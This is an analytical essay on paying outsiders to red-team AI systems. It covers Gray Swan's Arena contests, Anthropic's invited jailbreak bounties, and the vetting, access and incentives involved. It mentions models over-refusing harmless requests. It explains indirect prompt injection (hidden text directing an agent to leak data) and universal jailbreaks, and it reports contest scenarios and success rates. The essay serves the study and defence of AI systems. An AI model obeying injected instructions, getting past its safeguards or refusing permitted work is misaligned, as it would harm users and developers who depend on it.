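# Paying outsiders to attack AI systems: incentives, vetting and hidden loyalties

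## What it means to pay people to attack an AI system

AI developers and some government institutes pay outsiders to attack AI systems by finding inputs that make the systems break their rules. The aim is for developers to find and fix weaknesses before someone with worse intentions exploits them. Some of these attackers are specialists on contract, and others are strangers who signed up on a website.

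Kameron Bettridge, a 23-year-old security engineer at the games company Blizzard Entertainment, is one of the outsiders paid to attack AI systems. Forbes' *This AI Startup's Army Of 15,000 Hackers Pressure Test Claude* describes how he joined a challenge run by Gray Swan, a Pittsburgh startup that tests AI models for the companies that build them. He had to get unreleased models from companies like OpenAI and Anthropic to misbehave, for instance by leaking medical records or printing the full lyrics of "Hotel California". In almost a year he entered more than 1,000 challenges on Arena, Gray Swan's contest platform, and earned $10,000, or less than $10 a challenge. At first he did it for fun. "I've never been a true supporter of AI fully," he told the magazine, and watching a model fail amused him. Later he came to think the testing mattered, because anyone can now use very strong models.

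Nothing in that account suggests that Bettridge is a risk to anybody. But when companies paid him to attack their models, he had a job elsewhere and mixed feelings about their product. People disagree about whether a developer needs to know such things before it pays someone.

### The basic terms

Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system, with its owner's permission, to find its weaknesses. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the name to a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for its own forces and red ones for the enemy. The RAND Corporation used red for the Soviet Union in its Cold War simulations, and in the 1980s the US National Security Agency used red teams to test classified computer systems. Majumdar and colleagues complain that AI developers have narrowed the idea. A red team used to question a whole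 plan, including whether to go ahead with it, while an AI red team mostly looks for flaws in a finished model. The complaint seems fair, but the narrow version is better suited to prizes and bounties, probably because an organiser can count flaws in a model and put a price on each.

Suppose a bookshop puts a chatbot on its website and tells it never to offer discounts. The shop then pays a student to spend an afternoon trying to talk the chatbot into offering one. This is red-teaming, and it differs from an ordinary attempt to cheat because the shop has given permission.

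If the student succeeds, their message is a jailbreak, an input that makes a model give help that its developer trained it, or set it up, to refuse. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses the word more strictly, for prompts that get harmful content out of a system, such as instructions for building weapons. Contest organisers use it more loosely, which is why song lyrics became a contest target.

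A universal jailbreak is one method that defeats the safeguards on most or all questions in a dangerous field. In the bookshop, it would be a paragraph that a customer could paste in front of any request to get a discount on any title in stock. In *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), FAR.AI, a nonprofit that does AI security research, counts an attack as universal when it succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. Using publicly documented techniques, FAR.AI found a universal jailbreak on xAI's Grok 4.5 for roughly $58. The same search found none on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, where FAR.AI puts the cost above $14,200.

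The last term, indirect prompt injection, applies to AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser or a mail account. The attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. Suppose someone asks an agent to summarise their email, and one newsletter contains white text on a white background that tells the agent to end every summary with a limerick. The user didn't write that text and can't see it. This is the main difference from a jailbreak, in which the attacker is usually the user. Forbes' *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini*, a Bosnian edition of the Bettridge article, describes a more harmful case that Gray Swan's software looks for on behalf of the data company Snowflake, in which text on an outside website tells a company's agent to email unpublished earnings figures to an attacker. MIT Technology Review's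 *Meet GPT-Red* (2026) reports that OpenAI's work on an automated in-house attacker focused mostly on prompt injection.

### Five ways to engage an attacker

Developers find human attackers in roughly five ways. The work can look much the same in all five, but they differ in how much the organiser knows about the attacker and how much it hands over to them.

Piece-rate crowd work splits the job into small tasks and pays a fixed sum for each, whether or not the attack succeeds. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 published exercises and methods, 38 of which used human testers. The participants ranged from crowdworkers and laypeople to licensed professionals, and they spent between thirty minutes and two weeks on the work. Some of the instructions were very loose, such as Anthropic's in 2022, which amounted to "make the AI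 behave badly".

An open competition offers prizes, and anyone who meets basic legal conditions may enter. Gray Swan's contests work this way, and governments have taken part in them. Gray Swan (2025) announced that the US AI Safety Institute would join its British counterpart in judging one. An invited bounty also pays for findings but admits only people the organiser has selected. Anthropic and OpenAI have both run invited bounties.

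A contracted specialist works for a fee. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) lists individual experts, academic groups and specialised firms among the outsiders who may do this work. Scientists, for instance, tested how well OpenAI's o1 models could develop protocols for biological experiments. A contractor can also bring in its own crowd. When a developer hires Gray Swan and Gray Swan pays someone like Bettridge to attack the model, what the developer knows about him depends on what Gray Swan asked.

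Finally, a developer can use its own employees. Ahmad and colleagues recommend internal teams for the early stages of a campaign, and when legal problems or trade secrets make it impractical to use outsiders. *Organization Matters* (2025), an interview study of red-teaming practice, found that in-house teams were consistently small and that students and recent graduates often did the work.

The table gives the typical arrangement for each form. Individual programmes depart from it.

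| Form | Who may join | What the organiser knows about them | What they can access | Pay | Who controls the findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piece-rate crowd work | Anyone on the platform who takes the task | A worker account and perhaps past ratings | A model behind a test page | Fixed sum per task | The organiser |
| Open competition | Anyone who meets basic legal conditions | An account, a score history and whatever a prize payment requires | Usually a model with its safeguards on | Prizes for successful attacks | The organiser; entrants keep quiet for a set period |
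| Invited bounty | People the organiser selects | Whatever it asked before inviting them | A model on sale or an unreleased one | Reward per finding | The organiser, often under a non-disclosure agreement |
| Contracted specialist | People or firms the developer hires | A CV, references and a contract | Whatever the contract allows, sometimes a model without safeguards | Fee for time or for the project | The developer, under contract |
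| Employee | Staff | A personnel file and daily contact | Potentially every version, from early training onwards | Salary | The developer |

Entrants in open competitions keep some control over their findings. The rules of Gray Swan's *def con 33* contest forbid them to share successful jailbreaks until at least 30 days after it ends, but that particular rule no longer restricts them once the ban is over. Gray Swan also has a commercial use for the submissions. According to Forbes, it trains two of its products on Arena data: an automated attacker and a filter that blocks harmful inputs and outputs.

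People also move between these forms. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reports that top performers on the public Arena can be invited to work on real testing engagements, so a stranger can become something close to a contractor by scoring well.

Any comparison between the rows calls for caution, because participants' expertise and incentives are only two of the thirteen dimensions on which Feffer and colleagues found that red-teaming instructions vary. In a simulation of 22,500 attacks, they kept the attacking model and its method the same and changed only the instructions. Attacks succeeded more often when the instructions included worked examples and less often when they defined harm explicitly. The attacker was an AI, so the sizes of these effects may not carry over to people. But if a contest finds more problems than an in-house team did,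 some of the difference could come from what each group was looking for.

### Three things "vetting" can mean

Organisers who say they vet participants may mean any of three checks. A competence check covers skill and track record. An identity check establishes legal name, age, country and whether the person is on a sanctions list. A loyalty check covers affiliations, motives and conflicts of interest, including who else pays the person and what that payer would like to happen.

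A programme can run one of these checks without the others. Kahn reports that the top performer on the original Arena was a lawyer from Melbourne who happened to be good at tricking models. A recruiter looking for security experience would probably have passed the lawyer over. The leaderboard served as the competence check instead, but it measured only skill. A contest that asks winners for a passport before paying them checks their identity, but that doesn't establish who employs them. A developer could also ask a trusted colleague in its legal department to try to break the model, but might learn very little if the colleague lacks the skill.

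Bettridge would presumably pass competence and identity checks easily, since he has a security job, a public name and has done a thousand challenges. Only a loyalty check would bring up his remark about never having fully supported AI, and it isn't obvious how an organiser should respond to it. Disliking a product may well make someone better at breaking it, and a sceptic who talks to a magazine is less worrying than someone who hides an employer.

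Some common rules can be mistaken for vetting. Gray Swan allows each person one account, which deters people from entering under several names but does not establish who they are. A non-disclosure agreement (NDA) is a contract that forbids participants from revealing what they saw or found. It gives the organiser grounds to sue anyone who breaks it, but the organiser learns little about people's motives from their signing it. It also deters only people whom the organiser could find and sue.

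Employment partly combines the checks on skill, identity and loyalty. A job interview tests skill, and the payroll office needs a legal name. A salary gives the employer some influence over a person's loyalty but doesn't prove that the person is loyal.

### Extra access

How much any of this matters depends on a participant's extra access, meaning what they can see or do that an ordinary customer cannot. Ahmad and colleagues distinguish four levels of access for OpenAI's testers. From deepest to shallowest, these are an unreleased model with no safeguards, an unreleased model with some of its safeguards, an unreleased model with safeguards on both the model and the system around it, and the finished product as customers get it.

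Someone who attacks a model already on sale can do little that a subscriber couldn't do at home. The programme gives them permission and money, and it may also judge their attempts. In Gray Swan's *def con 33* contest, software scores each submission and immediately shows the entrant whether it counted, which is a small form of extra access.

Access to an unreleased model, or one with its safeguards off, raises a further concern. When the safeguards are off, a tester needs no jailbreak, because little or nothing stops the model from answering. The organiser then has to worry about testers obtaining any dangerous knowledge the model holds, as well as about leaked attack methods. Ahmad and colleagues note that the deepest level of access has limits, because early-stage models tend to be harder to use and less helpful, and may not show the full extent of what the finished model can do.

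Gray Swan runs both kinds of programme. Its chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that every model on the public Arena has guardrails. The company also runs private arenas for the leading AI developers, sometimes with unguarded models, where it uses vetted participants who sign NDAs. The checks therefore get stricter as participants get more access, which is reasonable, though "vetted" could refer to any of the three checks.

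Testers who see a model before its release, as in Bettridge's challenge, also have extra access, even if every safeguard is on. In some contests, Gray Swan limits what entrants can learn by hiding the models' names. Entrants in its regular practice contest, *Proving Ground*, risk disqualification if they try to identify a model. Early access can create a conflict of interest even for testers who mean no harm and break no law. Ahmad and colleagues worry that testers, who often have research interests or business stakes of their own, may gain an unfair lead over competitors.

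### Where people disagree

Supporters of open entry would pay anyone who wants to take part, because nobody can predict who will find the next weakness. Others would pay only outsiders they have vetted, because they think a good attacker with the wrong loyalties is worse than no attacker. A third group would keep the work in-house, where the developer already knows the people and can limit what information gets out.

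These camps disagree on four questions. Which arrangement exposes more of the weaknesses that matter? What different behaviours do prizes, bounties and salaries encourage? What could a hostile participant do with their access, including keeping quiet about a weakness they have found? Would vetting stop such a person, or mainly turn away honest people?

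## The case for paying anyone who turns up

Supporters of open entry point out that nobody screens real attackers. Once a model is on sale, any customer can try to jailbreak it, and anyone who can send an email can try an indirect prompt injection on an agent that reads the inbox. A developer that tests only with people it has vetted leaves out much of the public it is about to sell to. Gray Swan (2024) made a similar argument when it launched the Arena, saying that professional red-teaming is important but that "it is impossible to predict what will happen when a model goes public". An open contest lets a developer see some of what will happen before release, in a setting it controls.

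Developers often test models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test cases and cheaper than paying people. In *Current State of AI Agent Security*, a talk published by FAR.AI, Gray Swan co-founder Andy Zou says a good benchmark score can give "a false sense of security" because the attacks don't adapt to the defence. A person whose first attempt fails will try something else. On the Arena, Zou says, developers test their models "against essentially the whole world of red-teamers". People's ability to adapt is a good reason to use them, but it doesn't by itself justify letting in everyone, because a small team of vetted people would adapt too.

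They have two further arguments. The first is that the value of a finding doesn't depend on who found it, because open contests pay for things the organiser can check for itself. Suppose a professor of computer security and someone who hopes the bookshop from earlier goes bankrupt each send the shop a message that makes its chatbot offer a discount. The shop can test either message by pasting it into the chatbot, and the weakness it has to fix is the same. If the professor had instead offered an opinion, such as "this chatbot is safe to launch", the shop would have needed to know something about the professor to judge it.

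Checking takes a little more work than the bookshop example suggests, because a model's replies vary from one run to the next. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on re-running a sample of successful attacks from one of the Arena's contests on the models they had originally beaten. Many failed the second time, though on the Claude and GPT models at least half worked again. An organiser therefore has to repeat an attack to learn how reliable it is, but can do so without knowing the attacker's name. The argument has a bigger gap, because it covers only the findings people hand in, and a hostile entrant may keep one back.

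The other argument is that open entry brings in a wider variety of people. Gray Swan's *Test Safety at Scale*, a sales page for the Arena, claims that "23,000+ people think differently than any internal team" and points to their range of languages and cultures. The page offers no comparison with an internal team, so the claim is advertising. The idea is still reasonable, because Gray Swan found its Melbourne lawyer only by letting strangers try.

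### From sign-up to prize money

The largest Arena contest with published results ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind provided the prizes. Gray Swan's contest page, *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge*, and *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), a later paper by researchers from Gray Swan and AISI, explain how it worked.

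Entrants opened an account on the Arena website, then picked a scenario and a model to attack. In one scenario, the model acted as a clerk with access to the medical records of 100 patients and was told to look up only the current user. The entrant had to get it to reveal another patient's record. In another, the model sold insulin under a legal price cap of $35 a vial, and the entrant had to get it to charge at least $350.

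Gray Swan simulated the agents' tools, so looking up a fictional patient's record or completing an insulin sale had no effect outside the test. Simulation makes open entry much more tolerable, since a stranger can attack an agent in charge of a hospital's files without getting access to any real patient records.

Each model appeared under an alias. In the later contest that Dziemian and colleagues describe, every entrant saw a different set of aliases in alphabetical order, so the model at the top of the list was effectively random. This stopped entrants from all concentrating on one famous model and made the comparison between models fairer.

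Entrants who thought they had succeeded submitted the conversation, and an AI judge ruled on it almost at once. Anyone who disagreed could appeal to human experts from AISI or its American counterpart, then called the US AI Safety Institute. Gray Swan announced the American judges only on 2 April, four days before the contest closed, so the British institute had presumably handled most of the appeals by then.

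The later contest judged attacks in two ways, and 32 of its 41 scenarios used both. A program checked whether the agent's actions matched the forbidden action, and a language model scored the agent's final reply out of ten, for instance on whether it concealed the attack from the user. The program's result leaves little to dispute, because the agent either deleted the file or didn't. The model's score depends more on judgment. Dziemian and colleagues chose a pass mark of seven from experience with earlier contests and did not tune it on the new data. So the claim that anyone can check a finding is strongest when success is an action in a simulated world, and weaker when it depends on judging a piece of text.

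Successes in the 2025 challenge counted towards several leaderboards. Gray Swan released new scenarios every week, in four waves, so that latecomers could still win something, and it set aside $100 for each of the first fifty newcomers to succeed. The top ten entrants could also get a fast-tracked job interview at Gray Swan or AISI. AISI, a British government institute, was thus willing to pick job candidates from a leaderboard of people it hadn't vetted, though it presumably requires more of its employees than of entrants.

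Gray Swan paid winners only once they had earned at least $100, and carried smaller sums over to later contests. For its August 2025 contest at DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas, Gray Swan said it would pay through Stripe, an online payments company, and would help winners in countries that Stripe doesn't serve.

### The rules that stand in for vetting

Gray Swan's rules mostly govern what entrants do rather than who they are. The 2025 challenge kept the usual limits: one account each, no identifying the models, and no sharing of successful attacks until 30 days after the end. Entrants also had to write their attacks by hand, without scripts or bots. In Arena contests without their own secrecy rule, secrecy lasts only until Gray Swan has awarded all the prizes. In its later *Machine-in-the-Middle Challenge* (2025), a contest on hacking with coding agents, Gray Swan threatens to ban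 rule-breakers from future events as well as disqualify them.

As of June 2025, the Arena's terms add some conditions on entrants. They must be 18 or older and cannot take part from Russia, North Korea, Iran, Syria or Cuba. Gray Swan's employees, its current contractors and people involved in its internal testing cannot win prizes. Entrants also declare that they know of no contract, including one with a present or former employer, that conflicts with taking part.

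The terms say that, at payout, Gray Swan "may confirm the legality" of sending money to winners who live outside the United States. Winners are responsible for their own taxes and for finding out whether their country lets them accept the prize. The terms describe no other checks at that stage, and don't require a passport or any other document or commit Gray Swan to looking up winners' names on a sanctions list. A ban on five countries is cruder than such a list, which names particular people and companies wherever they live. It also allows entrants from every other country, including China.

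Winners probably go through some identity check anyway, because payment companies generally need a legal name and bank details before they send anyone money. But an entrant who wins less than $100 never reaches that check, and entrants can attack models for weeks before anyone checks who they are.

The terms contain no loyalty check. The declaration about employers comes closest, but it seems meant to protect Gray Swan from a lawsuit over someone else's trade secrets, and a person with something to hide could still agree to it. In the Machine-in-the-Middle contest, anyone who wanted a prize had to complete a survey, but Gray Swan used it to measure how much AI tools improved people's hacking. If Gray Swan looks more closely at anyone, it seems to do so later, when it considers top performers for confidential work.

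Entrants also grant Gray Swan and its partners a permanent, worldwide licence to use and share their submitted attacks for any purpose. On the page for the 2025 challenge, Gray Swan assured entrants that it "doesn't train our defenses on your attacks". This is hard to reconcile with the Forbes report that the company trains its filter on Arena data. The assurance may have covered only that contest, or the policy may have changed, and the licence is broad enough to allow either.

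### What almost 2,000 people did in a month

Almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes in the 2025 challenge, making about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models across 44 scenarios. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded. Every model failed repeatedly, and participants produced every kind of misbehaviour the organisers had asked for.

About 3.4% of attempts in this contest worked (62,000 of 1.8 million). *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* gives a success rate of 12.7% because it divides successes by user sessions, and an entrant could make several attempts in one session. The two figures imply an average of just under four attempts per session. Both are legitimate, but reading 12.7% as the chance that a single message works would overstate that chance almost fourfold.

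Indirect prompt injections succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, while direct attacks in the chat window succeeded in 5.7%. So the agents were much worse at handling instructions hidden in material they read than at refusing a user who asked them outright.

The researchers then ran 4,700 of the successful attacks against 19 models. Most of the models broke their rules in nearly every scenario within 10 to 100 tries. Two of the 19, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o4-mini, had not been in the contest. This is good evidence that a finding is useful regardless of who found it, because attacks that strangers wrote for other targets exposed weaknesses in models those strangers had never tested.

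The contest is weaker evidence for open entry itself. No vetted team attacked the same 44 scenarios under the same rules, so we can't tell from the results how many of the 62,000 successes depended on letting everyone in. Many of the successes were also variations on a few techniques.

### The prompt injection contest

A later contest, whose results Gray Swan published in March 2026, set a harder task. Entrants had to use an indirect prompt injection to make an agent do something harmful and give the user no sign of it in its final reply. Over three weeks, 464 people competing for $40,000 in prizes made 271,588 attempts on 13 models. They submitted 67,634 of these for a ruling, and 8,648 succeeded. The success rate was 3.2% of all attempts, or 12.8% of those submitted, so the choice of denominator matters here too.

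The success rate per attempt varied widely between models. Attempts succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 4.8% against Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. They succeeded less often against Anthropic's three models, at 1.3% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5. Entrants beat Gemini in all 37 scenarios that counted towards the final results, and Opus in 13.

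Dziemian and colleagues also tried the attacks that succeeded against each model on the others. Those that had beaten Opus worked on the other models between 44% and 81% of the time. But none of the attacks that had beaten Alibaba's Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus. A developer with a vulnerable model can therefore learn a lot from attacks on a competitor's stronger one, which is a reason for developers to enter their models in the same contest. In this contest, each participating developer received the attacks on its own models and on the openly available ones, while the British and American institutes received all the attacks.

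Successful attacks rose roughly in line with attempts throughout the contest, with no sign that the crowd was running out of ideas. This is some reason to admit more people and give them more time, although part of the rise came from the same tricks in new wording, because the researchers removed only exact duplicates.

The second detail is that single entrants wrote whole groups of nearly identical attacks that worked in many places. One person wrote all of the largest group, which covered 21 of the 41 scenarios and 9 of the models, and three others each wrote one of the next three groups. I doubt that any recruiter could have picked those four people out of 464 beforehand, and this may be the best evidence for open entry. But it can also support the opposite policy. If a handful of people supply the most powerful attacks, an organiser could run one open contest and invite only the winners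 the next time.

The American institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), helped with the analysis. In *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, CAISI stressed that at least one attack succeeded against each model, that the models differed sharply, and that more capable models were not reliably more secure. It called such competitions "a valuable tool for improving and assessing the security of frontier models", mainly because human attackers keep adapting, unlike fixed tests. CAISI is a partner in the work and gets data from it, so its assessment is not independent. It also praises competitions without discussing whether entrants should be vetted.

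The contest's entrants were unscreened, like real attackers, but in some ways they had an easier job. They could read the whole conversation into which they were inserting their attack, and they knew exactly which action they had to trigger. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe their rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are to single-turn attacks. That seems too confident, because the Arena also bans scripts and bots, and a criminal can use both.

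### Bigger prizes, wider invitations

The two contests with detailed results belong to a longer series.

| Arena contest | When | Prizes | What it involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaking Championship | September–October 2024 | $40,000 | 631 people made 100,000 attempts on 25 models |
| Agent challenge | March–April 2025 | $171,800 | Almost 2,000 people made 1.8 million attempts on 22 models |
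| Dangerous reasoning | May 2025 | $20,800 | Models that showed entrants their reasoning |
| DEF CON contest | August 2025 | $1,000 | One model, attacked over five days |
| Machine-in-the-Middle | November–December 2025 | $100,000 in cash and prizes | Hacking test networks, alone or with an AI agent |
| Indirect prompt injection | Results in March 2026 | $40,000 | 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models |
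| Relaunch challenge | October 2026 | $300,000 | A redesigned Arena for "people of all backgrounds" |

Gray Swan's *Latest News* dates the last of these to 20 October 2026 and describes its prize pool, which leading AI developers helped to fund, as the largest ever. That can only mean the largest on the Arena, because OpenAI had offered $500,000 in August 2025 in a contest on Kaggle, a website for data-science competitions. The $300,000 pool is still about three-quarters more than the 2025 agent challenge paid.

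The announcement presents the new contest as a way to find "the next generation of AI red teamers". Even if most newcomers find nothing useful, the organiser learns from their results which of them are good at the work, so part of the prize money can be seen as spending on recruitment.

### Exercises with a public purpose

Some open exercises have had aims other than finding as many flaws as possible. At DEF CON in August 2023, a volunteer group called the AI Village let people at the conference attack chatbots from several developers, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta. Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit that helped to run the event, counted about 2,200 participants, who each had 50 minutes. The White House supported the exercise, and the organisers brought in community-college students who would not normally attend a hackers' conference. The tasks covered political misinformation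 and bias as well as security.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses CAISI, took a similar approach in 2024 when it ran a pilot with Humane Intelligence that was open to any adult US resident, with or without a technical background. Those who did well in an online qualifying round could go on to an event in Virginia, where some teams attacked AI systems and others defended them. The pilot's identity requirements, age and residence, were slightly stricter on paper than those of the Arena, which admits most of the world, but it did no more than the Arena to check people's motives.

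The reasoning behind these exercises differs from Gray Swan's and partly conflicts with it. If the goal is to make an agent leak a medical record, it doesn't matter who succeeds. But a chatbot might give advice about welfare benefits that sounds fine to an engineer and would get a claimant into trouble. Someone who has claimed benefits is more likely to notice, and their experience is part of the reason to believe them. A broad crowd is useful in this kind of testing because its members disagree about what counts as harm. This supports wide participation, but it also gives an organiser a reason to ask people about themselves, which the Arena mostly avoids.

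### Who decides what the crowd looks for

Critics of public contests object that a crowd tests only what the organiser chooses. In 2025, almost 2,000 people attacked 44 scenarios, all of which Gray Swan and its partners had written. An entrant who thought a different scenario was more dangerous could not win money by demonstrating it.

Weedon (2025) makes this point in *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals*, an essay about the $500,000 contest on Kaggle. She commends OpenAI for inviting the public to take part, but asks who decides which risks are worth addressing and what counts as evidence of them. OpenAI wanted "novel" vulnerabilities in two models that it was releasing for anyone to download and modify. Weedon notes that the focus on novelty overlooked familiar harms, such as false information or unhealthy attachments to chatbots, and that it was unclear which known problems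 OpenAI had already dealt with.

The objection is accurate, but it isn't specific to open entry. A developer also decides what its contractors and staff will test, and can do so with less publicity. When Gray Swan publishes its scenarios, outsiders like Weedon can at least see what is missing and complain. Organisers can also widen the brief. The 2025 agent challenge, for instance, paid for examples of models refusing harmless requests, which is the opposite failure from a jailbreak.

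However, the wider the brief, the less an organiser can rely on automatic checking and the more it has to trust somebody's judgement. Gray Swan can let in thousands of strangers because a program can tell within seconds whether an agent took a forbidden action. OpenAI's contest gave entrants more freedom over what to look for, so it needed a panel of judges to decide what was new and important. An open competition therefore works best when the developer already knows which outcome it fears and wants to find out how many ways there are to cause it.

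## The case for inviting only people who have been checked

An entrant who got Gray Swan's simulated seller to overcharge for insulin gained nothing that could hurt anyone, because the vials and the sale were fictional. If the task had been to make a model explain how to produce a biological weapon, the winner would have instructions that might help someone kill people. The organiser of an open contest would know little about them beyond an account name.

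Supporters of invited bounties point out that in biology and chemistry, both a model's answer and the method used to get it can be dangerous. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) warns that a universal jailbreak effectively turns a model into one without safeguards. Anyone who has such a method can go on to ask questions that the organiser never thought of.

Jailbreaks, like ordinary software bugs, lose their value once the company fixes them. But a jailbreak may take longer to fix, because the developer might have to retrain a filter and then check that it doesn't block legitimate questions from chemistry students. The fix also can't take back answers that people have already obtained.

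Grading creates another problem, because it can tell participants, some of whom might be ill-intentioned, which of their forbidden answers are roughly right. Sharma and colleagues point out that non-experts can't check scientific claims for themselves, so a model helps them build a weapon only if its answers are reliable. An organiser that pays for answers has to score them, and participants usually want to know the result. In Anthropic's first test of this kind, participants learned which of their answers had passed. The researchers thought this made it a tough test of their safeguards, since a real attacker wouldn't get that feedback.

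An organiser can reduce the danger by choosing milder questions. Sharma and colleagues call the ten questions in their test "non-infohazardous", so presumably they thought them safe to hand out. But a universal jailbreak that works on mild questions will probably work on worse ones in the same field.

A developer can also give people more access once it has checked them. In October 2026 OpenAI gave SecureBio, an organisation that tests AI models for biological risks, several unreleased variants of GPT-6.2 Astra, including one with no biological safeguards. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early variant that, with its external filters off, rarely refused one set of dangerous requests. SecureBio sent OpenAI its preliminary findings within four days, and OpenAI supplied a variant that refused every request in the set. The variants with full safeguards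 had refused all these requests, so someone who tried them only on those variants would have missed the problem. SecureBio is closer to a contracted specialist than to a bounty hunter, but few people would want OpenAI to post a model without biological safeguards on a public contest site.

The case is weaker for models already on sale, because people whom the developer turns away can still attack those at home.

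### Anthropic's bounty on HackerOne

Anthropic runs its bounty through HackerOne, a company that manages programmes in which firms pay outsiders to report flaws. By August 2024, it already had an invite-only bounty there for its released models. That month, *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program* announced a round to test safeguards Anthropic had not yet released, with up to $15,000 for a new universal jailbreak in fields such as biological weapons and cybersecurity. Anthropic encouraged experienced AI security researchers to apply, along with anyone who had shown skill at jailbreaking language models.

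In May 2025, Anthropic (2025) raised the maximum reward to $25,000 for a short round on an updated version of the safeguards. People from the earlier round took part, and newcomers could apply. When the round ended, Anthropic moved the participants to a new programme covering Claude Opus 4. By March 2026 it was running a standing bounty that pays up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak.

Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) describes an invitation-only program. Anthropic reviews applications as they arrive and invites the people it accepts through HackerOne. They sign an NDA and open a developer account with a HackerOne email alias. Anthropic then gives them a set of harmful biological questions and free use of a test version of its most advanced model, with the same filters that customers face. Participants can report a jailbreak at any time. Anthropic scores the model's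 answers for detail and accuracy and pays on a sliding scale, at its sole discretion.

Participants usually get only modest extra access. The model behaves like the one on sale, but they can attack it for free and with permission, and they know which questions count. Occasionally, Anthropic also runs targeted rounds that let participants study filters it hopes to launch later.

The NDA is strict. Participants may reveal that the programme exists and that they belong to it, but without Anthropic's agreement they may not reveal the questions, details of the filters, other participants' names or any jailbreak, even one Anthropic has already fixed.

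These terms fit the argument about dangerous findings, but Anthropic has given a more mundane reason for restricting entry. In 2024 it said that starting with invitations would help it refine its processes and give timely feedback, and that it planned to open the initiative more broadly later. In May 2025 it again cited the need for timely feedback. It had also run a public challenge that February, with 339 participants according to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*, so it doesn't seem to rule out letting strangers attack safeguards of this kind. Anthropic may have restricted entry as much to limit its workload as to limit the hazard.

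In July 2026 Anthropic added a separate HackerOne programme for Claude Fable 5, where security researchers can submit jailbreaks that unlock help with cyberattacks. *Anthropic Cyber Jailbreak Bug Bounty & Severity Framework (Para Fable o "Mythos")* (2026), a post on the Spanish security blog El lado del mal, explains how Anthropic rates the severity of these reports. It considers how easily others could discover the method, how easily someone could turn it into a tool, and how much it unlocks. All three criteria measure the danger of the method rather than of the particular answer it produced in the report.

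### The first classifier test

The round that Anthropic announced in August 2024 produced the most detailed public account of an invited bounty. Participants attacked a prototype of what Anthropic calls Constitutional Classifiers, which are filters placed around a model, in this case Claude 3.5 Sonnet. An input filter checks what the user sends, and an output filter checks the model's reply as it is generated and can stop it midway. Anthropic trained both on examples that language models generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content.

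About 800 people applied and Anthropic invited 405. Sharma and colleagues say they chose people for their available time, red-teaming experience and "demonstrated ethical judgment". Applicants described their experience and answered open-ended questions. Claude 3 Opus, another of Anthropic's models, scored the answers from one to five for effort, skill and ethics, and Anthropic admitted the highest scorers. It recruited six people by other routes. The group included university professors, professional red-teamers and motivated newcomers.

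Sharma and colleagues estimate that 183 of the 405 people invited (45%) were active. They counted people as active if they had made at least 15 queries and been blocked by the filters at least three times, so the estimate may leave out a few who tried briefly and gave up.

Participants received ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear topics, along with a description of how the safeguards fitted together. They had to find one method that would get the model to answer all ten. The researchers had put the same questions to models trained to help without refusing, and a participant's answer counted if it earned at least half the average score of those models' answers. For most of the programme, participants could submit a report, learn which answers had passed and try once more.

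Anthropic paid up to $15,000 for a report, depending on how many of the ten questions the report answered. It paid out $95,000 in total, including almost $3,000 for surveys that asked participants how long they had worked. Anthropic needed the surveys because it could see people's queries but not the hours they spent thinking between them. The researchers divided the usage logs into blocks of time and counted the blocks in which each person had sent a query. They then used the survey answers to set the length of a block.

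This gave an estimate of 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. The "over 3,000" hours in the paper's summary is the cautious end of that range. The middle estimate may be too high, because the calculation relies on self-reported hours, which people tend to overstate. If accurate, it means each active participant worked about 26 hours on average, which is a lot of work with no guarantee of being paid for a jailbreak.

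Participants submitted 113 reports, and none contained a universal jailbreak. Nine reports answered more than six questions at the half-detail standard. When the researchers required as much detail as an unrestricted model would give, no report answered more than five. The best participant answered six by that standard across all their reports. Only four reports answered the hardest question, while more than thirty answered the easiest. Even the better reports' scores may overstate the attackers' success, because many of those reports earned points without obtaining much that a weapon-maker could use.

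One report did at first appear to answer everything. Anthropic found that the output filter had correctly flagged the harmful text, but a mistake in the surrounding software let the reply continue for up to 128 tokens, or roughly a hundred words. Sharma and colleagues conclude that developers should test the whole installation as well as the filter, which is sensible because a real attacker could exploit a fault in either.

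The prototype also had a large advantage over anything Anthropic could sell, because it was so cautious that it would have refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's website. The result therefore shows that 183 people working under these rules failed to find a universal jailbreak in a very strict system. Anthropic later built less obstructive versions, and SecurityWeek reports that outsiders spent more than 1,000 hours on a bounty before the release of Claude Fable 5 without finding a universal jailbreak either.

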